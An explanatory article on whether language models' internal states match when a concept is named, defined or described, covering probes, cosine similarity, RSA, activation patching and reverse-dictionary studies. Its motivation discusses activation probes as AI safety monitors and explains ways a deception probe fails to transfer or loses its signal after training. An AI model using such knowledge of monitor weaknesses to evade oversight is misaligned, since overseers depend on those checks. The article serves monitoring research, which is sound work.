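# Do Language Models Represent a Concept the Same Way When It Is Defined and When It Is Named?

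## What it means for two internal states to represent the same concept

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, convert text into long lists of numbers and compute their output from those lists. Researchers can record the numbers and look for patterns in them to learn what a model is processing. A pattern may correlate with a grammatical property such as the plural, a language such as French, or a concept such as deception.

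A prompt can convey a concept in several ways. For the concept DECEPTION (capitals distinguish the concept from the word), it can use the English name, "deception", or the Spanish name, *engaño*. It can give a definition, "causing someone to believe what one knows to be false", or a paraphrase of that definition, "getting a person to accept something you know isn't true". It can also describe an example, such as a car dealer who assures a buyer that a car has never been in an accident while the repair bill sits in his desk drawer. A human reader recognises the same concept in all of these, although they share few words. Whether the model's internal states also have something in common is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as "in common".

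The question matters in practice to people who supervise AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that typically one model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. That works less well if the monitored model doesn't write out its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that this makes inspecting internal activations more urgent. The usual tool is a probe, a lightweight classifier that takes the model's activations as input while the model generates text (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). Probes began as a diagnostic technique, and researchers have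 since turned them into active safety monitors (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect deception, using sentences that contain the word "deception". In use, the model will process definitions, translations and, above all, situations where the word never appears. The probe will work on these inputs only if the internal states they produce match the training states in the respect that the probe measures.

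### Tokens, layers and where to read a state

A model first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at a single token. Both add their output to what is already there. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, write this as

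h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + MLP_ℓ + Σ_j a_(ℓj)

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and a_(ℓj) is the output of attention head j in that layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A *state*, in what follows, is the vector at one token and one layer. The word commits nobody to a view of what the vector stands for; *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of how different fields talk about representation, adopts "internal state" for the same reason.

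Because attention only reaches backwards, a token's state can't draw on later tokens. In "causing someone to believe what one knows to be false", the state at "someone" therefore depends on only the first two words. The model can't have combined the whole definition before its last token, so that token is a natural place to read the definition. Likewise, the last token is the natural place to read a name that the model has split into several tokens.

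Studies also differ in which tokens and layers they measure. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, followed each description with a phrase ending in "called" and read the state at that word, and also averaged the states over the description's tokens. The state at "called" can draw on the whole description, but the model also predicts the next word from it, so it mixes what the text has described with what should come next. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) includes a method that places a word in the question "What is the meaning of the word…?" and averages the states over the word's tokens. It leaves out the vectors from before the first layer, since these mostly reflect the word's spelling and identity. For whole sentences, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, either average the last few tokens or join their vectors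 end to end. They regard the last token alone as a poorer version of both. Averaging discards word order, which helps in matching paraphrases but hurts in matching grammar. A similarity score therefore applies only to the tokens and layer it was measured at, and two studies can disagree simply because they measured different ones.

### Directions and probes

A state made of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a line along which some property may vary, say from harmless to harmful. The score of a state x along a direction w is the dot product w · x, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. A linear probe consists of a direction and a threshold, and it classifies a state as having the property if the state's score is above the threshold.

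The simplest method is the difference of means, which finds the direction by subtracting the average state of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. The threshold is the score of the midpoint between the two averages. Many studies use logistic regression, which finds the direction by optimisation, and others use sparse autoencoders to find directions without labels.

Three dimensions are enough to show how the various senses of "same" come apart. Imagine a model whose states have only three numbers, and four of its states:

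- HARM named: (3, 4, 0)
- HARM defined: (3, 0, 4)
- BREAD named: (1, 4, 0)
- BREAD defined: (1, 0, 4)

The first number depends only on the concept, the other two only on the form.

### Closeness

The plainest reading of "same" is that two states lie close together. Researchers usually measure this with cosine similarity, which compares where two vectors point and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

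Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of u · u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For the two HARM states, the dot product is 9 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 9/25 = 0.36. For named HARM and named BREAD, the dot product is 3 + 16 = 19 and the lengths are 5 and √17, so the cosine is 19/(5√17) ≈ 0.92, and named HARM is far more similar to named BREAD than to defined HARM by this measure.

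In real models, a high cosine can mislead just as a low one can. *From Associations to Activations* warns that a transformer's states crowd into a narrow cone, so two vectors may look similar only because all of them do. A cosine of 0.9 between a name and its definition therefore means little unless it is compared with the cosine between that name and the definition of something else. Cárdenas Piepereit addresses this by requiring the right name to score higher than ten control names that are about as familiar to the model and have a similar number of tokens.

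### A shared part

Two internal states can be far apart and still share a component. Suppose the model's state when HARM is named is the sum of a concept part, (3, 0, 0), and a form part, (0, 4, 0). Its state when HARM is defined has the same concept part but a different form part, (0, 0, 4).

The coordinates of a real model aren't labelled like this, so researchers estimate the parts by averaging. Acevedo and colleagues average the states of one sentence's translations into six languages. The features specific to each language roughly cancel, leaving an approximation of the meaning. They also average the states of sentences that share a sequence of parts of speech but differ in meaning, which leaves an approximation of the grammar. To remove a part S from a state X, they subtract the portion of X that lies along S: X − (X · S / |S|²) S. In the toy model, plain subtraction is enough. The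 two named states average (2, 4, 0) and the two defined states average (2, 0, 4). Subtracting the named average from the named states and the defined average from the defined states turns both HARM states into (1, 0, 0) and both BREAD states into (−1, 0, 0). The cosine between HARM's two forms rises from 0.36 to 1.

A concept part plus a form part may not account for everything, however. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study networks that encode a shape and a colour, and their analysis carries over to concept and form. Let s be +1 for HARM and −1 for BREAD, and c be +1 for a name and −1 for a definition. One can then write any four states exactly as

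x = m + s·a + c·b + s·c·d

with m the overall average, a the effect of the concept, b the effect of the form, and d an interaction, the portion of the concept's effect that flips when the form changes. The difference between HARM and BREAD is 2(a + d) among names and 2(a − d) among definitions. Yang and colleagues call the cosine between these two differences *abstraction*, α. When a and d are perpendicular,

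α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |d|² / |a|².

In the toy model, a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 2, −2) and d = 0, so α = 1. The two HARM states have a cosine of only 0.36, yet the step from BREAD to HARM is identical in both forms. A study that reports only the cosine between states has therefore not measured how similar the steps are.

### Interchangeability

Another test is whether replacing one state with the other changes what the rest of the model does. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the technique for this, activation patching, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter saves some of the model's activations on one input, runs the model on another input with the corresponding activations overwritten by the saved ones, and observes how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues use the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum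 is in", which leads to "Rome". If copying a state from the first run into the second makes the model answer "Paris", that state was sufficient to produce the answer in that context. To compare names and definitions, the experimenter copies the state produced by a definition into a different prompt and checks whether the model continues as it would if the name had appeared there.

The toy states show why the result depends on the test. Swapping one HARM state for the other doesn't change the output if the later layers use only the first number, whatever the cosine between the states, but it does if a later layer uses the second number to decide whether to repeat the last word. Patching therefore shows that two states are interchangeable for a particular purpose at a particular layer.

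The test also needs comparisons, because inserting almost any description of an object might make the object's name more likely than an empty prompt does. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore also inserts descriptions of other objects, descriptions of a closely related object, and random vectors. Even with these comparisons, two states that are interchangeable in the prompts tested may not be interchangeable in others. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally cannot show whether that component's effect would stay the same if an earlier component changed.

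### One detector for both forms

The most direct sense of "same" for someone who monitors a model is that a detector built from one form works on the other. Researchers call this transfer, and they test for it by training a probe on one form, freezing it, and scoring it on another.

A difference-of-means probe trained on the two named items has the direction (3, 4, 0) − (1, 4, 0) = (2, 0, 0). Their midpoint, (2, 4, 0), scores 4, which we use as the threshold. Defined HARM scores 6 and defined BREAD scores 2, so the probe classifies both definitions correctly, though it was trained only on the named items.

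Now train on named HARM and defined BREAD instead. The direction is (3, 4, 0) − (1, 0, 4) = (2, 4, −4), and the midpoint (2, 2, 2) scores 4 + 8 − 8 = 4. The threshold happens to be the same. The results are not:

| Item | State | Score, probe from the two names | Score, probe from named HARM and defined BREAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM named | (3, 4, 0) | 6 | 22 |
| HARM defined | (3, 0, 4) | 6 | −10 (missed) |
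| BREAD named | (1, 4, 0) | 2 | 18 (false alarm) |
| BREAD defined | (1, 0, 4) | 2 | −14 |

The second probe classifies all of its training examples correctly but gets both of the others wrong. The model is unchanged, but this training set paired harm with names and bread with definitions, so the resulting direction mostly tracks whether a concept is named or defined. A developer could make this mistake without noticing, by taking harmful examples from a list of terms and harmless ones from an encyclopedia. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses the term *perfect aliasing* for cases where two candidate labels agree on every training example, so the examples cannot show which of the two the probe measures.

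Most studies report transfer as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector is picking up something related to the property but tends to rank negative cases above positive ones.

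AUROC ignores the threshold, so it can make a detector look better than it is. Across all four items, the faulty probe ranks three of the four HARM–BREAD pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. Within each form, it scores HARM higher than BREAD (22 versus 18 for the names, −10 versus −14 for the definitions). A researcher who computed AUROC separately for each form would therefore report 1.0 both times, even though the probe gets half the items wrong at its actual threshold.

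For a probe moved from one context to another, Yang and colleagues derive an approximate error rate of Φ(−α|u| / 2σ), where α is the alignment between the two directions, u is the difference between the two classes in the new context, σ is the spread of the probe's scores there, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The error falls as alignment improves. But the formula similarly centres the scores on the new context's midpoint, which someone running a monitor can do only if they know which form each input takes.

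### Transfer and separability

A model may still represent a concept in the new form when transfer fails. For example, if the two named states stay the same but the definitions change to (2, 0, 5) for HARM and (2, 0, 3) for BREAD, the probe trained on the names gives both definitions a score of exactly 4, an AUROC of 0.5. A new probe trained on the definitions has the direction (0, 0, 2) and separates them without error. The concept is separable in each form, but along perpendicular directions, and α is 0.

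Some of the frozen probes in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lost accuracy when the formatting of the text changed, and the paper likewise notes that a failed transfer does not show that the information is absent. Neuroscientists routinely test separately whether a variable can be decoded and whether the decoder works across conditions. In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) measured both ordinary decoding and cross-condition generalisation, and found that some variables in monkeys' prefrontal cortex could be decoded but did not generalise across conditions.

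Separability alone is fairly easy to achieve. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, a study of image models, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property even from a random network, provided the network is wide enough. They treat transfer between two drawing styles as one of several stricter tests. Training a probe on both forms at once is no substitute for testing transfer. In the altered example, the direction (1, 1, 1) with a threshold of 6 gives both HARM states a score of 7 and both BREAD states a score of 5, although the two forms share no concept direction. Such a probe may be useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the model encodes the concept in one way.

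A probe can fail to transfer between forms for two reasons. The training set may have confounded concept with form, in which case better-matched examples will fix the probe. Or the model may use different directions for different forms. The developer then has to collect examples of every form that matters, and may miss some.

### Comparing many states at once

Comparing states one pair at a time becomes unwieldy with dozens of concepts in several forms. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the whole pattern of relationships among the states. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) explains that the original version tabulates how dissimilar the brain's responses to each pair of stimuli are. Work on language models often tabulates similarities instead. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey,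 notes that such tables make it possible to compare two sets of states without first aligning their coordinates.

Opiełka and colleagues use RSA as follows. For N prompts with states v_1 to v_N, compute the cosine of every pair, R_ij = cos(v_i, v_j). Build a second table, D, in which D_ij is 1 if prompts i and j share a concept and 0 if they do not. The score is

RSA = ρ(R_ij, D_ij), over all pairs i > j

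where ρ is Spearman's correlation, which compares the rank order of two lists. A high score means that prompts about the same concept tend to have the more similar states. Replace D with a table of which prompts share a form, and the score measures organisation by form.

RSA on whole states gives most weight to whatever varies most, which in the four original toy states is the form. Across their six pairs, the RSA score is 0.85 for form and −0.43 for concept, even though the first number in each state perfectly separates harm from bread. Taken alone, these scores would wrongly suggest that the model's states are organized by form regardless of meaning. Subtracting each form's average raises the concept score to 1.

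### Information a model holds and information it uses

Closeness, RSA and probes show what an observer can find in a state, but not whether the model uses it. If the later layers of the toy model ignored the first number, a probe would still distinguish HARM from BREAD without error, even though the difference would have no effect on what the model wrote.

Philosophers have long required more than correlation to call a state a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. In his example, a map of Toronto carries information about both the city's streets and the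 ink the printer had in stock. A person who navigates by the map uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

Experiments show that the parts of a model that best reveal a concept are not always the ones that drive its answers. Jayabahu steered a model by adding a probe's direction to its states. In some settings, a direction that could be used to recover the truth perfectly had little effect on the model's answers. Opiełka and colleagues found that the attention heads with the highest concept scores in RSA were largely different from the heads that patching identified as driving the answers.

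Changing what a model does requires a direction that the model uses, but a probe used only for monitoring can rely on information that the model doesn't use, as long as that information keeps tracking the concept. Because the model's behaviour doesn't depend on this information, further training might weaken or reverse the signal without changing the output, and the operator would find out only by testing the probe again.

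## Reverse-dictionary tests: from a definition to the word

A reverse dictionary takes a definition or description and gives the matching word, which helps novelists and translators who know what they mean but can't find the term. Researchers use the same task to test language models. Given "Earth's natural satellite", a model should produce "moon". It should also produce "moon" from "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", an example from *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The two descriptions share no content words with each other or with the answer, so a model can't pass by copying or by matching spellings.

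If the name and the definitions of MOON all lead to a common internal state, a model should pass this test easily. But passing it doesn't prove that such a state exists, because the model might produce the word some other way.

### Networks trained on dictionaries

Hill, Cho and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Understand Phrases by Embedding the Dictionary*, trained neural networks to convert a definition into the vector of the word it defines. The target vectors came from word2vec, a program that gives each word a single fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. The networks had to learn to send "a tall, long-necked, spotted ruminant of Africa" to a point near the existing vector for "giraffe". In one version, training minimised the cosine distance between the network's output M(d) for a definition d and the word's vector v:

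loss = 1 − cos(M(d), v)

The training data consisted of about 900,000 word-definition pairs from five dictionaries and Simple English Wikipedia. To answer a query, the system listed the words whose vectors were closest to the network's output.

For one of the tests, ten native English speakers wrote descriptions of 200 common words, such as "when you like one thing more than another thing" for "prefer". A recurrent network, which processes the words in order, put the right word among its first ten candidates for 38% of the descriptions. Adding up the word2vec vectors of the words in the description did so for only 7%, so a word's vector isn't simply the sum of the vectors of the words that define it. But a trained network that ignored word order reached 36%, so most of the networks' accuracy apparently came from which words a description contained rather than their order.

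Definition modelling is the inverse task, in which a system receives a word's vector and generates a definition. Mickus, van Deemter and colleagues (2022), in *Semeval-2022 Task 1*, ran a competition called CODWOE on both tasks. They reasoned that if a word's vector and its definition hold the same information, it should be possible to compute either from the other. They supplied definitions and vectors in five languages and asked the teams not to use pretrained models, which would have brought in outside knowledge of meaning. Some of the vectors encoded only a word's spelling, as a control.

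The scores were low. When the best entries predicted a word2vec vector from a definition, between 15% and 23% of the test words, depending on the language, still lay closer to the prediction than the right word did. Guessing would give about 50%. Generating definitions went worse. One team checked 200 of its own system's definitions by hand and judged 52% of them irrelevant, and across the competition the vectors that captured meaning rarely did much better than the ones that captured only spelling. Mickus and colleagues put some of the blame on small datasets and crude scoring, and concluded that the question of whether the two hold the same information remains open. (Later experiments, which belong with translation, generate definitions from states transplanted between prompts.)

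Chen and Zhao (2022), in *A Unified Model for Reverse Dictionary and Definition Modelling*, trained one network on both tasks and passed the word and its definition through a shared layer. Part of the training loss penalised any distance between the two in that layer. For dictionary definitions of words absent from training, the right word had a median rank of 18, compared with 79 for a plain network. This result can't show whether names and definitions would converge without such training, because the training pulled them together.

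### Models that are only prompted

A prompted test does not change the model's weights. The experimenter writes a few descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, then adds a new description and an arrow, and lets the model continue. The examples indicate what kind of answer to give. Nobody has trained the model specifically to link definitions to names, so any such link must come from its ordinary training in predicting text.

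Today's models may well have been trained on the dictionaries used in these tests, so a definition that was "unseen" for the networks of 2015 may be familiar to a modern model. With this caveat, the improvement has been large. Almeman and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *GEAR*, prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, for candidate words, averaged the candidates' vectors and picked the nearest dictionary entry. This method ranked the right word first for 89% to 93% of the 200 human-written descriptions, depending on the prompt. The best earlier trained system in their comparison scored 43%.

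The studies most directly relevant to internal states come from a group at Fudan University. The first, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tested 15 open models with roughly one to thirteen billion parameters. Most of the descriptions came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 concrete objects. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected word or a listed synonym. Accuracy rose quickly with the first few examples and levelled off at 12 to 24 examples. With 24 examples, it ranged from 46.5% for the smallest Pythia model to 78.3% for LLaMA2-13B. Without any examples, when the prompt continued the description with "can be called as", accuracy was 25 points lower on average.

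The second study, from 2025, focused on a larger model, LLaMA3-70B. The model named 79.5% of the objects correctly after one example and 89.5% after 24, with little gain beyond that.

### Altered pairings and reworded descriptions

Both studies also gave the models misleading examples. In 2024, Xu and colleagues paired every description in the prompt with a random word. LLaMA2-13B's accuracy fell to 0.1%, compared with 57.2% when it had no examples. Pythia-6.9B still got 47% right, compared with 60.1% with correct examples. So the stronger model stopped matching words to descriptions when the examples didn't match, while the weaker one largely kept doing so. Whether a definition leads to its name therefore depends on what the rest of the prompt implies about the task, at least for the stronger models.

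The 2025 experiment altered only one pair of description and word in the prompt. This pair used the same description that the model had to name at the end, but gave it a false label (a capital letter, a random string or an unrelated word). When this was the only example, LLaMA3-70B copied the false label. As the experimenters added correct pairs for other objects, the model gradually switched to the right word. The smaller LLaMA3-8B switched less reliably and never fully recovered its normal accuracy.

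Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model infers concepts from their relations to one another rather than just looking words up. The result rules out copying from the prompt but not lookup in memory, because a model that had memorised the dictionary would also ignore a false label once the other examples made the task clear.

Rewording the definitions is a better check on memory. The group had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write three new definitions for each object, and LLaMA3-70B still named 83% correctly. Memorising the original definitions can't explain that result, though the new ones may have kept some of the telling words. On 21,402 WordNet entries, which include verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns, accuracy was 71.6%. Very common verbs such as "have" and "make" may be especially hard to define precisely. The lower accuracy matters for anyone interested in abstract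 concepts such as DECEPTION or HARM, because nearly all the detailed results below concern objects such as hedgehogs and crepes.

Shuffling all the words of a description lowered LLaMA3-70B's accuracy only to 77.5%. The model uses word order but keeps most of its accuracy without it, much as the order-blind network of 2015 succeeded without it. Word order hardly matters for recognizing a description of a hedgehog, but it matters much more for definitions of deception, which depend on who does what to whom. "Causing someone to believe what one knows to be false" contains the same words as "causing one to believe what someone knows to be false", but the deceiver and the deceived are swapped. Accuracy at naming objects is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can distinguish such definitions.

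### Similarities among the states that descriptions produce

Both studies also recorded the models' internal state at the final arrow, when a model has processed the whole description and is about to produce the word. Xu and colleagues (2025) took this state from the second-to-last layer.

The researchers first tested whether the relations among concepts stay the same when the examples in the prompt change. For each set of examples, they tabulated how similar the model's states were for every pair of concepts, and they correlated the tables. This is representational similarity analysis (RSA), except that both tables are measured instead of one being predicted. The table for one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the table for 120 examples, and the table for 24 examples had a correlation of 0.97 with it.

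A high correlation of this kind doesn't require the states themselves to stay put, because they could all move together and keep their relations. The group therefore also computed a parallelism score. For two concepts A and B in two contexts, it is

cos(A₁ − B₁, A₂ − B₂)

averaged over all pairs of concepts, where the subscripts mark the context. This is the same kind of measurement as the abstraction α in the toy model. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.974. So the steps between concepts hardly depend on which examples come first, provided there are enough of them. Each concept, however, came with the same description in both contexts. The study calls the structure "context-independent", and here the context is the set of examples and not the form in which the concept arrives.

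The states also agree with human judgements in several ways:

- **Similarity ratings.** On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the correlation with the ratings was 0.776. Fixed word vectors from FastText, a program similar to word2vec, reached 0.464.
- **Odd one out.** People saw pictures of three objects and chose the one that didn't belong. The states predicted 52.4% of the choices. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement among people puts the ceiling at about 67.7%.
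- **Categories.** Assigning each object to the category with the nearest average state was right 90.6% of the time, against 77.9% for FastText.
- **Features.** When the prompt asked for ratings, such as the speed of various animals, the median correlation between the positions of the states and people's ratings was 0.817 over 52 combinations of category and feature. These states came from a rating prompt and not from the reverse-dictionary prompt.

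Some of the grouping by category could come from shared words, since dictionary definitions tend to name the category (a crepe is "a small very thin pancake"). But the 2024 study also tested LLaMA2-13B's state at the end of the description, just before the arrow, and category accuracy there was 75.9%, compared with 90.4% at the arrow. The description was the same in both cases, so shared words can't account for the whole effect.

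Xu and colleagues compared the language model with the brain using scans of three people who looked at pictures of 720 kinds of object. They trained a linear model to predict the activity at each point of the scan from the language model's states, and tested it on objects left out of the training. The predictions worked best in higher visual areas, which respond to categories such as faces, places and bodies, and explained considerably more than FastText vectors did. They missed much of the activity in early visual areas. The states also captured colour poorly, and texture and shape only somewhat better. *Large language models without grounding recover non sensorimotor* (2025) reports a compatible pattern, in which models resemble people most on features unrelated to the senses, less on sensory features and least on movement features.

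These results suggest that the states are more than arbitrary codes for words. But they show organisation only among states produced by definitions. Names could produce an equally well-organised set of states along different directions.

### The link to reasoning

Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that models that did better at the reverse dictionary also did better on commonsense reasoning benchmarks. Reverse-dictionary scores did not correlate with grammar scores, which they take as a sign that the link with reasoning doesn't just reflect general ability. However, most of the models had nearly the same grammar scores, so a correlation would have been hard to detect.

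The 2025 study compared 67 models. Models whose similarity tables more closely matched LLaMA3-70B's tended to have higher average scores on seven language and reasoning benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But size and training data could produce both the closer match and the higher scores, and larger models also named more objects correctly (a correlation of 0.915 with size). Xu and colleagues caution that models don't necessarily use these states when they generate ordinary text.

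### Why the right word doesn't imply a shared state

A language model predicts the next token by scoring every token in its vocabulary. Leaving aside a final rescaling, the score of token w is the dot product h · u_w, where h is the model's last state and u_w is the token's vector. The model ranks "moon" first if h · u_moon is larger than every other score. Because h has several thousand dimensions, two very different states can both meet this condition.

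A perfect score on a reverse-dictionary test doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on named concepts will work on defined ones. In the altered toy model from the previous section, the states were (3, 4, 0) for HARM named, (1, 4, 0) for BREAD named, (2, 0, 5) for HARM defined and (2, 0, 3) for BREAD defined. Suppose the model outputs "harm" when the three numbers add up to more than 6, and "bread" otherwise. The sums are 7, 5, 7 and 5, so the model would score 100% on the test, but a probe trained on the two names can't distinguish the two definitions.

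The 2024 study came close to testing this in a real model. As a baseline, Xu and colleagues gave the models prompts in which a word led to itself, "dog ⇒ dog", and read the state at the arrow there too. They also recorded states for the word without any examples. Each kind of state then went through the same tests separately, with these results for LLaMA2-13B:

| State | Category accuracy | AUROC for features |
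|---|---|---|
| At the arrow after a description | 90.4% | 0.966 |
| At the arrow after the word itself | 87.1% | 0.967 |
| For the word alone | 70.1% | 0.955 |
| At the end of the description, before the arrow | 75.9% | 0.945 |

Each feature was a property such as "lives under water" and had its own classifier. Names and descriptions score almost equally in the first two rows, but not for every model. For LLaMA2-7B, category accuracy was 89.0% after a description but only 44.0% after the word. The feature scores distinguish little, since FastText vectors also reach 0.951.

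Even the near-equal rows show only that the classes are separable within each kind of state, because the experimenters trained new classifiers for each kind. To measure transfer, they could have trained a classifier at the arrow after "dog" and tested it unchanged at the arrow after "a domesticated descendant of the wolf". They already had the states for this test, both taken at an arrow where the model is about to produce "dog".

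Even that comparison would have a weakness. Two states so close to the output may be similar because the model is about to produce the same word, whatever happened in earlier layers. A comparison at the name itself has the opposite problem, since the states may differ because the model is already predicting what follows "dog". Cárdenas Piepereit notes that neither study compares several layers or patches activations, and therefore compares the description's state with the name's state layer by layer and transplants the description's state into another prompt.

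## Comparing and transplanting the states left by a description and by a name

Cárdenas Piepereit's November 2026 comparison was inspired by the experience of knowing what a technical object does without knowing a word for it. Psychologists call this having a word on the tip of the tongue.

The experiment used 200 concrete nouns and three small open models, Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini, with between half a billion and just under four billion parameters. Each noun had a newly written description and a paraphrase of it, and 177 nouns also had a gloss from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. On average, a description and its paraphrase shared only 3.6% of their combined vocabulary.

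For the description, the model read three worked examples, then the description, then the words "This object is called", and the state came from the token "called". For the name, the model read only "This object is called violin" (an invented example), and the state came from the last token of the name. The model predicts a different next word at each of these tokens, so any resemblance between the two states can't come from predicting the same word.

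### Ranking the right name among eleven

The similarity test is a contest between names. For each description, the right name competes with ten control names. At each layer, the test computes how similar the description's state is to each of the eleven name states and notes the rank of the right name. The score is the reciprocal of that rank: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third. Guessing would give

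(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11) / 11 ≈ 0.2745

on average. Plain cosine similarity would distort the ranking, because some states lie close to nearly everything and would win too often. The test therefore uses a corrected similarity that researchers first developed for word translation:

CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

where r(x) is the average cosine between x and its ten nearest neighbours among the states of the other kind. A name that lies close to every description has a high r and loses its advantage.

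The table gives the average score at each model's best layer.

| Form | Qwen2-0.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.760 | 0.903 | 0.909 |
| Paraphrase | 0.729 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| Dictionary gloss | 0.729 | 0.879 | 0.874 |

A score of 0.9 could mean, for instance, that the right name came first for four out of five objects and second for the rest. Picking the best layer afterwards inflates the score a little. When Cárdenas Piepereit shuffled which name counted as right and again took the best layer, the score exceeded about 0.33 only one time in twenty.

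However, the resemblance develops late. Halfway through the layers, the scores for descriptions were only 0.36, 0.39 and 0.42. At three-quarters depth they were 0.68, 0.82 and 0.90. The model is also preparing to output the name in the later layers, so the similarity might reflect only the upcoming word. Two checks provide evidence against this. The first used the logit lens, which computes next-token scores from a middle state as if it were the final one. It ranked the right name less well than the similarity test did at both depths, scoring 0.28 to 0.30 at half depth and 0.39 to 0.62 at three-quarters. The second check removed two directions tied to the name's tokens from the description's state, and the peak scores hardly changed (from 0.909 to 0.892 in Phi-3-mini).

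The ten control names match the right one in familiarity and length but not in meaning, so we can't tell from a high score whether the state identifies the object or only its category. If a description of a violin produced a state that amounted to "some musical instrument", that state would still match "violin" better than "ladder", "kettle" and eight other names of things that make no music.

### Asking the model to put the state into words

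The verbal read-out uses Patchscopes, a technique that uses the model to interpret one of its own states. The state is inserted into an unrelated prompt at a placeholder, here a question mark, and the model continues the text. If the state after a description of a violin contains something the model can use as the concept VIOLIN, "violin" should become a likely continuation. The score is again the reciprocal rank of the right name among eleven names, judged by their first tokens.

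Even at the best layer, the verbal read-out scored only 0.287 to 0.351. Qwen2-0.5B and Phi-3-mini stayed close to guessing, and SmolLM2-1.7B did only slightly better. Yet the similarity test could usually identify the right name from the same states.

### Transplanting the state into a naming prompt

Activation patching asks what the state can cause. The receiving prompt has the same three worked examples but an empty description, "this object", followed by "This object is called". The experimenter overwrites the state at the final "called" with the state from a prompt that contained a real description, and measures how probable the right name becomes. (Experiments on translation transplant states in much the same way between languages.)

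The unit for this measurement is the nat. It comes from taking natural logarithms of probabilities, so that a gain of 1 nat means the name has become e ≈ 2.72 times as probable:

gain = ln P(name, own description's state) − ln P(name, control state)

A gain of 0.7 nats doubles the probability, and a gain of 4.6 nats multiplies it by about a hundred. A name that started out very improbable can remain improbable even after a large gain. Cárdenas Piepereit also warns against comparing gains between models, because each model splits names into tokens differently.

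The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the control, and a description of a closely related object is a much stricter control than a description of an unrelated one. Suppose the target is a violin. A state from a description of a ladder makes the model likely to answer "ladder", which leaves little probability for "violin", so a state from the violin's description will make "violin" more probable if it contains almost any trace of music. A state from a description of a cello already contains information about music, strings and a bow, so the violin's state needs to contain something specific to violins to make "violin" more probable than the cello's state does.

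One kind of transplant copied only the state at "called". The other copied the states of all the description's tokens into a prompt whose description was the word "thing", repeated to match the length. The gains in nats for the newly written descriptions were as follows.

| Model | Control description | One token, half depth | One token, three-quarters depth | All description tokens, half depth | All description tokens, three-quarters depth |
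|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | Unrelated objects | 0.11 | 4.58 | 7.54 | 1.99 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Related object | −0.02 | 0.70 | 1.34 | 0.64 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Unrelated objects | 0.06 | 5.73 | 13.82 | 3.93 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Related object | −0.01 | 0.81 | 3.05 | 0.85 |
| Phi-3-mini | Unrelated objects | 0.15 | 13.11 | 16.61 | 1.11 |
| Phi-3-mini | Related object | −0.20 | 4.28 | 3.86 | 0.03 |

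The largest gains come from copying all the tokens at half depth, but they are the least informative. From the layer of the transplant upwards, the positions that held "thing" hold the states they would have held if the description had been there from the start. Only the closing words, "This object is called", were processed without the description in the earlier layers, and they can attend to the copied states in the remaining ones. The transplant is therefore close to pasting in the text, and a model that has read a description of a violin will give "violin" a higher probability than one that has read about a ladder. When the comparison is with the related object instead, the gains at half depth shrink to between 1.3 and 3.9 nats.

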